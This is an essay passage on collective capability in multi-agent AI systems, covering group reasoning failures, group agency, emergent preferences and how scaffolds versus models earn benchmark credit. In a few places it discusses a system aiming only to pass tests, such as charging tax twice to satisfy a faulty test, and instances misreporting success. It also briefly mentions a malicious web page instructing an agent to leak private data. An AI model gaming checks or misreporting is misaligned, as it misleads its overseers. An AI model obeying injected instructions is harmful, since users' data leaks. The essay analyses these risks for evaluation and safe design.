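Organisation can also make a group worse than its members, as it did in Hutchins's simulated networks. Psychologists study one way this happens with hidden-profile tasks. In these tasks, the members of a group together have all the facts they need, but each has only some, and the facts they all share point to a wrong answer. A meta-analysis of studies with people, which *Consilience* (2026) summarises, found that groups talked much more about shared facts than about facts only one member knew, and that they reached the right answer less often than groups whose members all had every fact.

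Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built 65 tasks of this kind for language models. In one, four instances must choose one of three places to shelter. All four are told that West City has hotels with supplies and that a bridge leads there. One is also told that the river is just below the bridge, and another that a dam upstream is about to release water. It takes both facts to show that the bridge is about to flood. The other two are given facts that count against a second place, and the right answer is the third.

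Averaged over 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, while single instances with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best group result, 67.1%, but a single instance of it with all the facts scored about 98%. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

People had the same trouble on three of the tasks, though the gap was smaller. They chose correctly 12.5% of the time before discussion and 38.5% after it, compared with 60.4% when each person had all the facts.

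The researchers chose most of the tasks in a way that makes a large gap likely. GPT-4.1 wrote 200 candidates, and they kept the ones it usually solved with all the facts and usually failed with only one member's share. The results therefore show what can happen when shared facts are misleading, but they don't measure how often this happens in ordinary work.

In these tasks, a group often lacks a capability that each of its members has. Any one instance could probably find the answer if it had all the facts, but the group has all the facts among its members and usually fails. When every instance had to state everything it knew at the start, GPT-4.1 groups went from 3.7% to 92.6% on 18 of the tasks, and Gemini 2.5 Flash groups went from 17.3% to 98.2%. The instances could reason from the facts once they had them, but they had not been telling one another enough.

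Asking the instances to share everything helped much less, bringing GPT-4.1 groups to 46.7% on three tasks. A fixed procedure did better, raising GPT-4.1 groups from 3.7% to 80% on the 18 tasks without changing the model or telling the instances that their facts differed. In each of two rounds, every instance stated one or two relevant facts and gave a reason why the leading option might be wrong, and then each summed up the evidence and voted.

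The best organisation also depends on the model, so an arrangement that helps one model can make another less accurate. Telling one of four instances to disagree with the others raised the accuracy of GPT-4.1 groups on three tasks from 23.3% to 49.2%, but lowered the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash groups from 88.9% to 30.6%.

### From shared facts to a decision

Even when a group's discussion brings up every fact, some can be lost before the group decides. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (Imel, Charradi and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a scaffold condenses a discussion into short notes and a separate instance decides from those notes. In one example, a supplier passed every safety inspection but took nine days to answer urgent repair calls. Both facts are true and relevant, but notes that keep only one of them could lead to the wrong choice.

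The researchers tested two simple rules for which facts to keep in the notes. The first favoured facts mentioned by the fewest instances. It did very well when those facts pointed to the right answer, but the researchers also made tasks where they pointed to the wrong one, and across all the tasks the rule did no better than choosing facts at random. The second rule, keeping the relevant facts, helped on average, but it let misleading facts back in because those were relevant too. Success depended on whether the facts that were kept favoured the right answer.

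More facts did not always help. On the 65 tasks from Li and colleagues, the small model Qwen2.5-7B chose correctly 91% of the time from notes that held only the facts known to just one instance each. Its accuracy fell to about 70% when the notes also included the facts that every instance knew, all of them true.

The deciding instance also gave extra weight to facts that the notes attributed to several instances. This would make sense if each had discovered the fact independently, but the researchers had given the same fact to all of them. Removing the names raised accuracy by 13 to 24 points in tasks where the shared facts were misleading. The repair system's planner could likewise treat one observation as three if two workers copied a third worker's note into their own reports.

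A group that holds all the facts may still fail to state them, keep them or weigh them properly. When the instances in Imel and colleagues' study held an ordinary discussion, the full transcript led to worse decisions than no notes.

To test the repair system for this, an engineer could divide the evidence about a fault among the three workers, then give all of it to one instance and compare the diagnoses. If the single instance did better, dividing the evidence would be a handicap, and the team would need an offsetting advantage, such as being able to read a program too long for one instance's context.

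## Does the collective have to be trying?

People can do something together that none of them is trying to do. If 30 shoppers each take a bottle of water before a storm, they may empty the shelf. Two of the arguments for ascribing capabilities to AI collectives seem to require more than this. Blomberg thought the case for calling a team a cognitive system depends on the team having some kind of agency. Harding and Sharadin define ability in terms of what happens when a system tries to do a task, where trying means that the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at the task.

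The repair system receives a goal when a user reports a fault, but it's less clear whether the system as a whole has that goal. On the most demanding view, it would have to be a group agent, a group that has aims and judgements of its own and acts on them.

### Three reviewers and a patch

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some groups are agents in their own right. Their argument starts from a voting puzzle called the discursive dilemma. Suppose three reviewers agree to release a patch if and only if it fixes the fault and breaks nothing else.

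| Reviewer | Does it fix the fault? | Does it leave everything else working? | Release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each reviewer is consistent, but the majority accepts both reasons for releasing the patch and then refuses to release it. Three people can answer two yes-or-no questions in 64 ways, and the majority contradicts itself in only six. But a group that makes many connected decisions will probably run into the problem. Pettit argues in *Groups with Minds of Their Own* that any group with declared purposes has to deal with it.

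The reviewers could vote on the two premises and let the conclusion follow, in which case they release the patch. Or they could vote only on the conclusion, in which case they don't. The second procedure leaves the group without a reason for its decision, because it doesn't determine which premise the group rejects. List and Pettit proved that no procedure can have all of these features:

- It accepts any votes, as long as each voter is consistent.
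- It gives every voter equal weight.
- It settles every question by the same rule, using only the votes on that question.
- Its results are always complete and consistent.

Voting on the premises gives up the third feature, since the votes on the premises settle whether to release the patch.

List and Pettit conclude that we can't infer a group's judgement from its members' judgements. The same nine answers lead to a release under one procedure and to no release under the other. Moen, in *Redundant Group Agency*, repeats a more striking case from Franz Dietrich and List. In a version adapted to the patch, debugging experts decide whether it fixes the fault and security experts decide whether it is safe. The debugging experts think it works but isn't safe, and the security experts think it's safe but doesn't work. The group accepts each team's verdict on its own subject and releases a patch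 that every member would have rejected.

List and Pettit define an agent as a system that has beliefs and goals and acts on them. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, they ascribe beliefs and goals to a system whenever that is the best way to predict what it will do, as when a chess player assumes that a computer wants to win. They think we have to ascribe some beliefs to the group itself, because a group has to overrule its members to stay consistent.

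The dilemma shows this more clearly for judgements than for aims. A spreadsheet could count the votes on the premises and derive the conclusion from them, and its results would always be consistent, but nobody would say it was trying to release good patches.

### What the members want

Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, accepts the voting puzzle but argues that the members' own beliefs and preferences explain what the group does. Suppose reviewer B chooses what the group votes on. B then determines the outcome, because the group rejects the release if B puts only the release to a vote and accepts it if B puts the premises to a vote.

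B can also block the release without controlling the agenda. If the group votes on the premises, B can say that the patch doesn't fix the fault while believing that it does, which turns the majority on that question to "no". Moen cites a theorem that when a vote has three or more possible outcomes, someone can gain by voting insincerely or setting the agenda strategically under every procedure except dictatorship. If B votes honestly and the patch goes out, Moen infers that B cared more about the premise than about the release.

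Moen concludes that group agency is at most a useful fiction, because we should ascribe no more minds than we need to explain behaviour. List and Pettit compare explaining a group through its members to explaining a person through their neurons, which would miss the pattern in what the person does. Moen replies that members, unlike neurons, have strategies.

Strategic voting can make a group hard to understand as an agent. In one of Moen's examples, all the members of a political party believe that greenhouse gases cause global warming, but most oppose a policy to cut emissions, so they vote against the scientific claim to make sure the policy fails. The party then officially denies a claim that all its members believe, and we can only understand why by looking at the members.

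Pettit (2014), in *Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions*, rejects the idea that group agents are fictions. Realists could answer Moen in several ways. One is to point out that his explanation still depends on how the group is organised, since B has a reason to lie only if the group votes on the premises. Moen treats the voting procedure as part of the members' surroundings, but a realist can treat it as part of the group. Moen also infers B's preferences from B's vote, so without independent evidence of what B wanted, his explanation would fit any result.

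Another answer is that explanations at the individual and group levels can both be useful. Of the 64 possible sets of answers, 16 lead to a release when the group votes on the premises. Someone who wants to predict what the group will do next may need to know that it considers the patch safe, but not which of the 16 occurred. Moen doesn't object to this in general, but he thinks strategic voting makes group-level explanations too unreliable.

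List and Pettit also suggest designing groups so that members benefit from being honest, or encouraging members to care more about the premises than the conclusion. Moen considers this unrealistic for people, but it may be easier with AI. A verifier that only runs tests has no preference about the result, and an engineer can often check whether a worker's report matches what it found. If the instances report honestly, an AI collective might be a better candidate for group agency than a committee. But the instances might not be honest, because training might reward a model for reporting success, and a model might also repeat what the others say.

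*Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) compares corporations with AI systems because both may be non-human agents that pursue goals and affect society. List tentatively argues that some AI systems, like some corporations, might qualify as morally responsible. Trying to repair software requires much less of a system than being morally responsible does.

### When a simpler model has one agent

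Moen and Pettit disagree about whether describing a group as an agent adds anything. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) turns this into a mathematical question about prediction. It uses causal games, which are diagrams of how decisions, chance events and payoffs affect one another. Each variable has a rule that determines its value. For a decision, the rule is a policy that specifies what to do given what the decision-maker observes.

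A policy π counts as an agent with utility *U* if it is always a best response to the rest of the game:

π(*c*) ∈ arg max*ₛ* E[*U* | *s*, *c*] for every *c*

Here *c* stands for all the other rules in the game, and *s* for the policies available. The condition is that if any of the other rules changed, the policy would change to one that gave the highest expected utility under the new rules. A rock meets this condition if every outcome has the same utility, because nothing it could do would be better. So Jørgensen and colleagues call an agent non-trivial only if it behaves differently in at least two settings.

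They then ask when a simple model is faithful to a detailed one, a relation called causal abstraction. Suppose two flatmates put £10 and £15 in a jar, and a simpler model records only the total of £25. If the first flatmate adds £5, we can add up the new contributions or add £5 to the old total, and we get £30 both ways. In general, a simple model is a valid abstraction if

P(τ(*V*) after *y*) = P(*V*\* after ω(*y*))

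where *V* is the detailed variables, *V*\* the simple ones, and *y* a change to the detailed model. The functions τ and ω translate values and changes into the simple model's terms. A group counts as one agent if a valid simple model replaces its members with a single decision-maker that responds rationally to some utility.

Their first example is actor-critic learning, a way of training AI systems that has two parts. The actor chooses actions that the critic predicts will earn a high reward, while the critic tries to predict rewards accurately. Suppose going left earns 3 points and going right earns 7. Once the critic has learned this, the actor goes right. If going left later earns 9, the critic learns the new value and the actor goes left.

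In an actor-critic system, the actor's only objective is a high prediction from the critic, and the critic's only objective is a correct prediction, so neither is trying to get the reward. But Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a model with one agent maximising the true reward is a valid abstraction of the pair. This explains why the pair seems to have an incentive to influence the state of the world that produces the reward, even though a standard method of finding incentives suggests that neither part has one.

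They also tested how well countries can be modelled as agents under different voting rules. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their country would pollute. They then changed how much individual citizens wanted pollution, as a tax or a campaign might, and used a model with one agent per country to predict the new levels. They compared the model's errors with those from predicting that pollution would not change.

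| Voting rule | Error when countries are agents | Error when predicting no change |
|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves: maximise total stated benefit, and charge voters for costs they impose on others | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median: choose the middle vote | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| Random dictator: let one random citizen choose | 5.077 | 4.645 |

Treating countries as agents worked well for the first two rules but not for the random dictator. This suggests that a group can be more or less like an agent depending on how it combines its members' choices. However, always predicting no change is an easy baseline to beat. To show that describing countries as agents helps, the researchers would also have to beat an equally flexible model that predicted pollution without ascribing goals. They present the simulation as a proof of concept with deliberately simple assumptions.

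### Preferences that appear in groups

A group can also develop a consistent tendency that its members don't show when tested alone. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) found this in a game in which agents repeatedly meet in random pairs and each choose one of two words. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. The agents remember their last five meetings, but nobody tells them to reach a group-wide agreement.

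The researchers ran the game with four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, using the same model for every agent in a group. To make large groups practical to simulate, they recorded how likely each model was to choose each word after every possible set of memories, then simulated the games from those probabilities. Groups sometimes strengthened a preference that the agents already had, sometimes developed one when the agents had none, and sometimes reversed the agents' preference. For example, GPT-4o had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but small groups of GPT-4o agents settled on "African" in 63% of runs, and large groups did so in every run.

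Adding up individual preferences does not explain the effect of group size. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". In small groups, a few lucky early matches can decide the result. In larger groups, the result depends less on luck and more on how the agents respond to what they remember. The size at which the result became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

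*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) found a related pattern in groups of 20 to 500 agents choosing between opinions. As groups grew, the majority's influence stayed about the same or increased slightly, while the agents' own bias tended to matter less.

It would be a mistake to infer that these groups want anything. Flint and colleagues describe very large groups with the equation

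d*xₖ*/d*t* = −*xₖ* + Σ*ᵢ* Σ*ⱼ* *xᵢ* *xⱼ* *Pₖ*(*i*, *j*)

where *xₖ* is the share of agents with memory *k*, and *Pₖ*(*i*, *j*) is the probability that an agent with memory *i* has memory *k* after meeting one with memory *j*. The equation contains only the agents' responses and the random pairing, with no term for a goal of the group. A test of one agent with an empty memory misses the preference because it doesn't show how the agent responds after several meetings. Each agent is playing for points, and the group ends up with a favourite word much as rainwater ends up in a ditch.

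METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that many AI agents had coordinated through a shared message board. Such coordination is stronger evidence of a common aim than a shared habit is, but we would still need to know what the agents' joint behaviour was directed at.

### What is the repair system trying to do?

We can find out what the repair system is trying to do by changing its circumstances, as Harding and Sharadin do with single models. Suppose a user reports that an invoicing program charges tax twice. The system might be trying to repair the fault, trying to make the tests pass, or just following a fixed script. These explanations predict different results:

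| Change | Repairing the fault | Making the tests pass | Following a script |
|---|---|---|---|
| The error is in another file | Edits that file | Edits that file | Edits the usual file |
| The user words the report differently | Same repair | Same repair | Same edit |
| One worker stops responding | Another worker takes over | Another worker takes over | The task stays undone |
| A faulty test demands double tax | Charges tax once and reports the test | Charges tax twice | Same edit |

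The first and third changes could rule out a script, but only the faulty test distinguishes aiming to repair the program from aiming to satisfy the verifier. The distinction matters because the planner accepts patches based on test results. A system that aimed only to pass the tests would still repair many faults, but we should expect it to fail wherever the tests were wrong.

The engineer has to test the whole system, because it may not be trying even when all its parts are. Suppose one worker removes a check to speed up the program, and another puts it back to make the program safe. If they undo each other's work all night, each is trying to do its task, but the final program is no evidence that the system is trying to repair anything. A system can also pursue something that none of its parts pursues alone, as the actor and the critic do when they pursue a reward together.

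If the repair system passes these tests, it is trying to repair the tax fault even though a user assigned that goal, just as a plumber who fixes a tap at a customer's request is trying to fix it. But assigning a goal isn't enough, because an instance may ignore its prompt. The goal has to affect what the system does, so that it changes its patch when the fault changes and finds another repair when something blocks the first.

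This is enough for Harding and Sharadin's definition, but it gives Blomberg's agency claim much less support, because a system can direct its output at a task without perceiving or reasoning as a group. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a group is at most a trivial agent if each part follows a rule that would stay the same no matter what else changed. The repair system's parameters and scaffold don't change during a run, so it could fail their test if we model each instance as a fixed rule for turning text into text. It might pass if we model how the system settles on a plan as it reads the code and sees test results.

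The repair system is also a poor example of List and Pettit's group agents. They don't count a group as an agent if one member dictates its judgements, and in this system the planner decides which patches to accept. An engineer could instead have the workers vote separately on whether a patch works and whether it is safe, and release any patch that passes both votes. The system might then release a patch that most of the workers would reject. This change would make the system a better candidate for group agency, but not necessarily better at repairing software.

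## How much of a success is the model's and how much the system's?

The hypothetical repair system fixes 72% of faults, whether or not it is trying to do so as a group. A company that wanted to fix more could buy a better model or pay engineers to improve the scaffold, and knowing how much each contributes would help it choose. Researchers study these contributions by repeating the same tasks while changing only the scaffold or only the model.

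### Five models in three scaffolds

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models on GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants that require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. The design gave each model three attempts at 53 easier and 86 harder questions in each of three scaffolds:

- **ReAct:** one instance alternates between reasoning and using tools.
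- **Planner-Actor-Rater:** a planner divides the task, an actor carries out the pieces, and a rater reviews progress and can ask for revisions.
- **Planner-then-executor:** the model writes a plan without using any tools, then receives the plan in a fresh prompt and carries it out.

Claude Opus 4.7 showed the largest difference. On the harder questions, it was right 84% of the time with Planner-Actor-Rater and 56% with ReAct, a gap of 28 points. These figures exclude attempts that failed because of a software error in the connection to Anthropic's servers. If those attempts count as wrong answers, the gap is 14 points. It isn't obvious which figure is better, because the error occurred when a model fetched web pages, so excluding those attempts may leave an easier set of questions.

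The scaffolds also had different tools. ReAct had a web browser, while the other two had a web search tool and a text editor. Compared with ReAct, those two multiplied Opus's odds of a right answer by similar amounts, about 3.3 and 3.6, so the tools they shared could explain much of the 28 points.

Planner-Actor-Rater and planner-then-executor had identical tools, so a difference between them is better evidence that organisation matters. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 86% of the harder questions correctly with planner-then-executor and 75% with Planner-Actor-Rater, though the margins of error overlap. Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three Anthropic models, got 23% of the easier questions right with planner-then-executor, clearly fewer than with Planner-Actor-Rater.

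Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds. The Anthropic models fit this prediction on the easier questions, where the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and three for Opus. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. These figures leave out the same failed attempts. Perhaps Opus could answer the easier questions with almost any scaffold, while the harder ones left more room for a scaffold to help.

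### Why the model can seem to explain everything

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They ran GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B in each of two scaffolds on tasks from eight scientific domains, such as simulating molecules and identifying unknown ions in a solution. The study included more than 25,000 runs.

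The researchers first gave each model short test questions about each domain and used the answers to estimate its abilities. Their formula for the chance of a correct answer is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

where θ is the model's ability, *b* the question's difficulty, and *a* how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance. The researchers then used these estimates, along with the task and the scaffold, to predict which runs would succeed. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variation that the predictions explained, and the domain and breadth of the task for 30.1%. The scaffold accounted for 1.5%.

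But the two scaffolds hardly differed. Both ran a single instance in a loop, and the main difference was whether the model requested tools in ordinary text or in a structured format. The researchers also counted tools as part of the environment, so any benefit from a search tool or a program that runs tests would not have been included in the scaffold's share. The 1.5% shows that changing the format of tool requests made little difference, but it doesn't measure how much a notes file, a verifier or a division of labour would contribute.

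Shares of variation always depend on which alternatives the researchers chose to compare. The repair system's four main results illustrate this:

| | Bare loop | Full scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 2% | 6% |
| Stronger model | 18% | 72% |

The standard calculation attributes 53% of the variation in this table to the model, 27% to the scaffold and 20% to their interaction. Suppose we replace the weaker model with one that repairs 16% of faults in a bare loop and 70% in the full scaffold, nearly as many as the stronger model. The scaffold then accounts for more than 99% of the variation, although the original system is unchanged and still repairs 72% of faults.

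### One model with two kinds of memory

ARC-AGI-3 tests players on unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules they have to work out. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. The higher score also cost less, at about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

The lower score came from the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes that the model selects. The higher score came from the Provider Adapter, which uses OpenAI's context management system to preserve the model's reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. A chess player would have a similar advantage if they could remember their analysis instead of reconstructing it from a few notes before every move.

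TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. On games it solved with both harnesses at the same reasoning setting, it used 49% fewer tokens in the Provider Adapter.

ARC Prize describes the Provider Adapter as carrying forward the model's own earlier work, and nothing in the description suggests that it supplies solutions, so it would be misleading to say that the adapter solved the games. But the model didn't score 99.9% with the Standard harness, so reports should name the harness with each score.

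Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but Astra used the Provider Adapter and Sol used the Standard harness. When both models use the Standard harness, the gap falls from 92.1 points to 54.9. The other 37.2 points come from moving Astra to the Provider Adapter. The split could be different if the harness were changed before the model, but calculating it would require Sol's score in the Provider Adapter on the same games.

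OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports the closest available result, a score of 38.3% for Sol with its reasoning retained and its older context condensed. That run used public games, so we can't subtract 7.8 from 38.3 to find the effect of the settings. Strands Agents, which makes agent software, claims an even larger effect for Claude Opus 5, with 99.95% in its own harness against an official 30.16%. The company is describing its own product, so the claim needs independent confirmation.

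The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports a rule for deciding which harnesses are fair, proposed by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet. He excludes harnesses that were built for the benchmark or that contain knowledge of its format. He allows general-purpose settings that every customer can use, as long as the tester reports the settings and the cost. The rule is sensible for a competition because it prevents developers from hiding answers in a harness. But it doesn't determine whether retained reasoning is part of the model, since a setting can be available to everyone and still contribute a lot to the result.

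### A scaffold that answers the questions

In the experiments so far, people designed the scaffolds, but in *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had one model write a scaffold for another. The tasks tested theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and want. A typical question describes someone who may or may not have seen an object move, then asks where that person thinks it is.

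Each builder model received 195 questions with answers and could write any code or prompts for its scaffold. It tested the scaffold on these questions, looked at the mistakes and revised it, usually about five times. The researchers then ran the finished scaffold on the full set of 3,900 questions, which the builder had no access to while working.

GPT-5.4-mini scored 48.8% without a scaffold. With scaffolds from various builders, it averaged 76.3% over 57 runs, and every run beat its score without one. With the best scaffold, built by GPT-5.5, it scored 91.2%. That scaffold corrected 1,717 of GPT-5.4-mini's mistakes and introduced 105 new ones. The larger GPT-5.4 scored 61.9% without a scaffold.

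Ordinary code answered many of the questions, so the small model can't be credited with all of this remarkable improvement. A program can often solve the simplest kind of question by checking whether the story says that the person saw the change. In runs where the researchers could trace each answer, scaffolds that answered more questions through code or fixed rules tended to score higher (correlation 0.72). In one run by Claude Opus 4.7, code answered nearly all the questions and scored 87.9%, so little of that score can be credited to GPT-5.4-mini.

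The correlation doesn't show that code caused all the improvement, because stronger builders may write both better code and better prompts. A scaffold by Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 87.0% although code answered only 46% of the questions. Nearly every scaffold also included simpler changes, such as making sure it could read the model's chosen answer. A model that reaches the right answer but writes it in the wrong format loses a mark, and a scaffold that corrects the format restores the mark without solving the problem.

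As a control, Qian and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini write scaffolds for itself. These averaged 70.6% in one coding environment and 65.6% in another, so the model could improve greatly without help from a stronger one. Scaffolds from other builders averaged 75.4% and 80.2% in the same environments. Part of the additional gain presumably came from what the stronger builders understood about the tasks.

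The researchers suggest the elicitation view, that scaffolds mostly recover abilities a model already has but fails to use. Their evidence is that models gained most where their original scores were lowest. But a program that ignored the model and always scored 90% would produce the same pattern, adding 50 points to a score of 40% and 10 to a score of 80%. The self-built scaffolds are better evidence of unused ability, though they also answered many questions through code.

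### Dividing 70 points

The repair system avoids one of these complications, because the scaffold contains no code that writes patches. Its score still depends on both the model and the scaffold. There are 70 points between the weaker model in a bare loop and the full system, and the four scores divide them into three parts:

- **Better model alone:** 18 − 2 = 16 points
- **Scaffold alone:** 6 − 2 = 4 points
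- **Both together:** 72 − 18 − 6 + 2 = 50 points

The 50 points appear only when the better model and the scaffold are both present. An engineer who tried to give the scaffold credit for whatever it added would get a different answer depending on which change came first:

| Order | Credit to the model | Credit to the scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Better model first, then scaffold | 16 | 54 |
| Scaffold first, then better model | 66 | 4 |
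| Average of both orders | 41 | 29 |

Averaging the two orders splits the 50 points equally. The model gets 41 points, its own 16 plus 25, and the scaffold gets 29, its own four plus 25. Game theorists call these shares Shapley values. The method treats both parts alike and assigns every point, so it may be a fair way to divide a bonus between the people who built them.

Instead of splitting the 50 points equally, we could divide them in proportion to what each change achieved alone. The better model achieved four times as much as the scaffold, so it would get 40 of the 50 points, bringing its total to 56 and the scaffold's to 14. Both methods account for all 70 points and are consistent with every success rate, so the four scores don't require an equal split.

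Even the figure of 50 depends on choosing to add percentage points rather than multiply ratios. The better model makes success nine times as likely in a bare loop, and the scaffold makes it three times as likely with the weaker model. Multiplying the 2% baseline by 27 gives 54%, so only 18 of the 72 points would need further explanation. Adding is a natural choice for a customer who counts repaired faults.

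The split also depends on what we count as one contributor. Suppose a safe needs three keys, and Ann has two while Bob has one. An equal split between people gives Ann half the credit, while an equal split between keys gives her two-thirds. Similarly, counting the notes file and the verifier as two contributors instead of one could change the model's share without changing any part of the system.

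Replacing the weaker model with the stronger one adds 16 points in a bare loop and 66 in the full scaffold. The 41 points are the average of these two gains, and no experiment produces a gain of 41, so they don't measure an amount of repair ability inside the model. The 29 points also don't show that the scaffold can repair software by itself.

The individual gains are more useful than the shares, because a company can use them to choose an improvement without dividing up credit for the 50 points. If a company has the weaker model in a bare loop and can afford only one improvement, it would do better to buy the stronger model than to build the scaffold. A company that already has the scaffold would gain 66 points from the stronger model.

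### Extending an ability or replacing one

Some philosophers and evaluators would object that a scaffold can make a system look more capable than it is. *From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) distinguishes compensation, where a scaffold extends an ability the AI system already has, from contortion, where it substitutes for an ability the system lacks. Reynolds proposes testing a system with its scaffold intact, damaged and removed.

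In an invented example, two systems both score 80% at retrieving information. The first drops to 70% when the testers corrupt part of its database and to 65% without the database. The second relies on text in its context, and drops to 45% and then 20% as the testers remove that text. Reynolds concludes that the database extends an ability the first system already has, while the text substitutes for an ability the second system lacks.

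Reynolds suggests rough thresholds for telling whether a scaffold extends an ability or replaces it. It extends the ability if performance drops by less than 20 points at each step and the system keeps a similar pattern of strengths and weaknesses. It replaces the ability if performance drops by more than 30 points at the first step or collapses almost completely at the second. Reynolds illustrates these thresholds with invented figures and hasn't tested them on real systems.

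Otto's notebook is a good test of the distinction. Suppose we ask Otto for 100 addresses that he has written down. With the notebook, he gets all of them right. If someone tears out 30% of the pages, he gets 70 right. Without the notebook, he gets almost none, so on Reynolds's test the notebook replaces a missing ability.

That seems true of Otto's biological memory, but Clark and Chalmers could accept it. Reynolds treats replacement as a reason to exclude the scaffold from the agent's score, while Clark and Chalmers treat it as a reason to include the notebook in the agent. Inga would also forget the addresses if an injury destroyed the part of her brain that stores them, but nobody would conclude that she had never known them. The removal test assumes that the notebook is outside Otto, which is the point in dispute.

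Reynolds allows that ordinary people extend their abilities with notebooks and calculators. Their use of tools persists over time and carries over to new situations, and they can still manage if they lose a tool. Otto's use of his notebook also persists and carries over, but he can't manage without it. The result also depends on the task. In Barack and Jaegle's version, Otto eventually reaches the museum without a notebook, so a test with no time limit would show no loss of ability.

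The repair system's classification depends on which piece of the scaffold the evaluator removes. Removing the notes file gives a first loss of 32 points, which is enough to count as replacement. Removing the verifier gives a loss of 21 points, which falls between the thresholds, and removing the search tool gives a loss of only two.

A large drop in performance when a component is removed also has different explanations in different systems. Losing the notes file greatly lowers performance, even though the file contains only what the instances wrote. Removing the code from one of Qian and colleagues' scaffolds might lower performance as much because the code was answering the questions. Substituting a weaker model distinguishes these cases. This test showed that the repair scaffold wasn't supplying ready-made patches, whereas a score that came entirely from code would stay the same.

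An experiment by Ríos-García and colleagues falls between these extremes. They gave models part of the record of an earlier successful run, including its reasoning and tool calls, and let them continue from there. When the task was to assemble a machine-learning pipeline, one or two steps were enough to improve results, and may have reminded the models how to start. When the task was to identify unknown ions or the structure of a molecule, models improved only if the record was nearly complete and so already contained most of the work.

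Replacing a model's ability with a scaffold can also make a system worse. Gemini-3.5-flash was already good at two of the four theory-of-mind tests, and scaffolds slightly lowered its average score on both. A rule that helps a weak model may overrule a strong model's correct answer.

### What evaluators should report

Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, argue that any assessment used in deciding whether to restrict, buy or certify an AI system must specify which component it credits. A single success rate can't do this. For a system like the repair system, an evaluator should report three things:

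1. **The configuration tested.** Besides the parts and the budget, this includes what the system carries over from one step to the next, which made a large difference to GPT-6 Astra's score. The report should also explain how the evaluator counted runs that technical errors interrupted, since this doubled or halved Starace's largest gap.
2. **Removals.** The evaluator should remove each important part in turn and give the new success rate. If ordinary code can finish a task without calling the model, the report should include how often that happened.
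3. **A weaker-model control.** The evaluator should test a weaker model in the same scaffold and in a bare loop, as well as the original model in a bare loop.

The loss from removing one part of the scaffold isn't that part's share of the total gain. In the repair system, the losses from separately removing the search tool, the verifier and the notes file add up to 55 points, but the whole scaffold adds only 54 to the stronger model. If the losses were shares, the rest of the scaffold, including the division of work between the planner and the workers, would have contributed minus one point. It is more likely that the parts affect one another. Notes about failed tests, for example, are probably less useful without a verifier to report the failures. An evaluator could check this by removing the verifier and the notes file together.

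Testing every combination soon becomes expensive. Three removable parts and two models give 16 configurations, and each needs enough tasks to distinguish a real difference from chance. An evaluator with a small budget could start with the four scores in the credit calculation, then remove the parts most likely to change a decision. For a buyer, one such part might be the verifier, if it depends on tests that the buyer's own programs don't have.

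### Designing the capability into the system

Most of these experiments take an existing system apart. *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, by Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, instead proposes that developers plan from the start for capabilities to appear only at the system level. Each agent would have deliberately limited abilities, information, permissions and resources, and would connect to the others through clear interfaces. A planner, a coder, an information retriever and a verifier could then together complete tasks that none could complete alone.

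Hyland and colleagues hope these limits would make harmful behaviour easier to prevent and faults easier to trace. For example, no single agent in a company assistant should have access to private data, untrusted web pages and unrestricted outside communication all at once, because a malicious web page could instruct it to send out the private data. They also want to limit the agent that coordinates the others, because with every ability and permission it would be the single powerful agent they want to avoid.

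The repair system follows this design only in part. An engineer can limit the workers' tools and permissions, but each worker runs the same model as the planner, so it has the same general abilities. Weaker models would limit those abilities more effectively, but the 6% success rate with a weaker model suggests that they could also destroy the capability the developers want. Hyland and colleagues accept that their approach may give less general capability for the same amount of computing, and they don't claim that it suits every task.

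Their paper is a proposal and includes no experiment showing that limited agents are safer in combination. Developers would still have to test the combination for harmful capabilities as well as useful ones. An agent that can read private data but can't send messages could pass the data to another agent that can, unless the interface between them prevents it.
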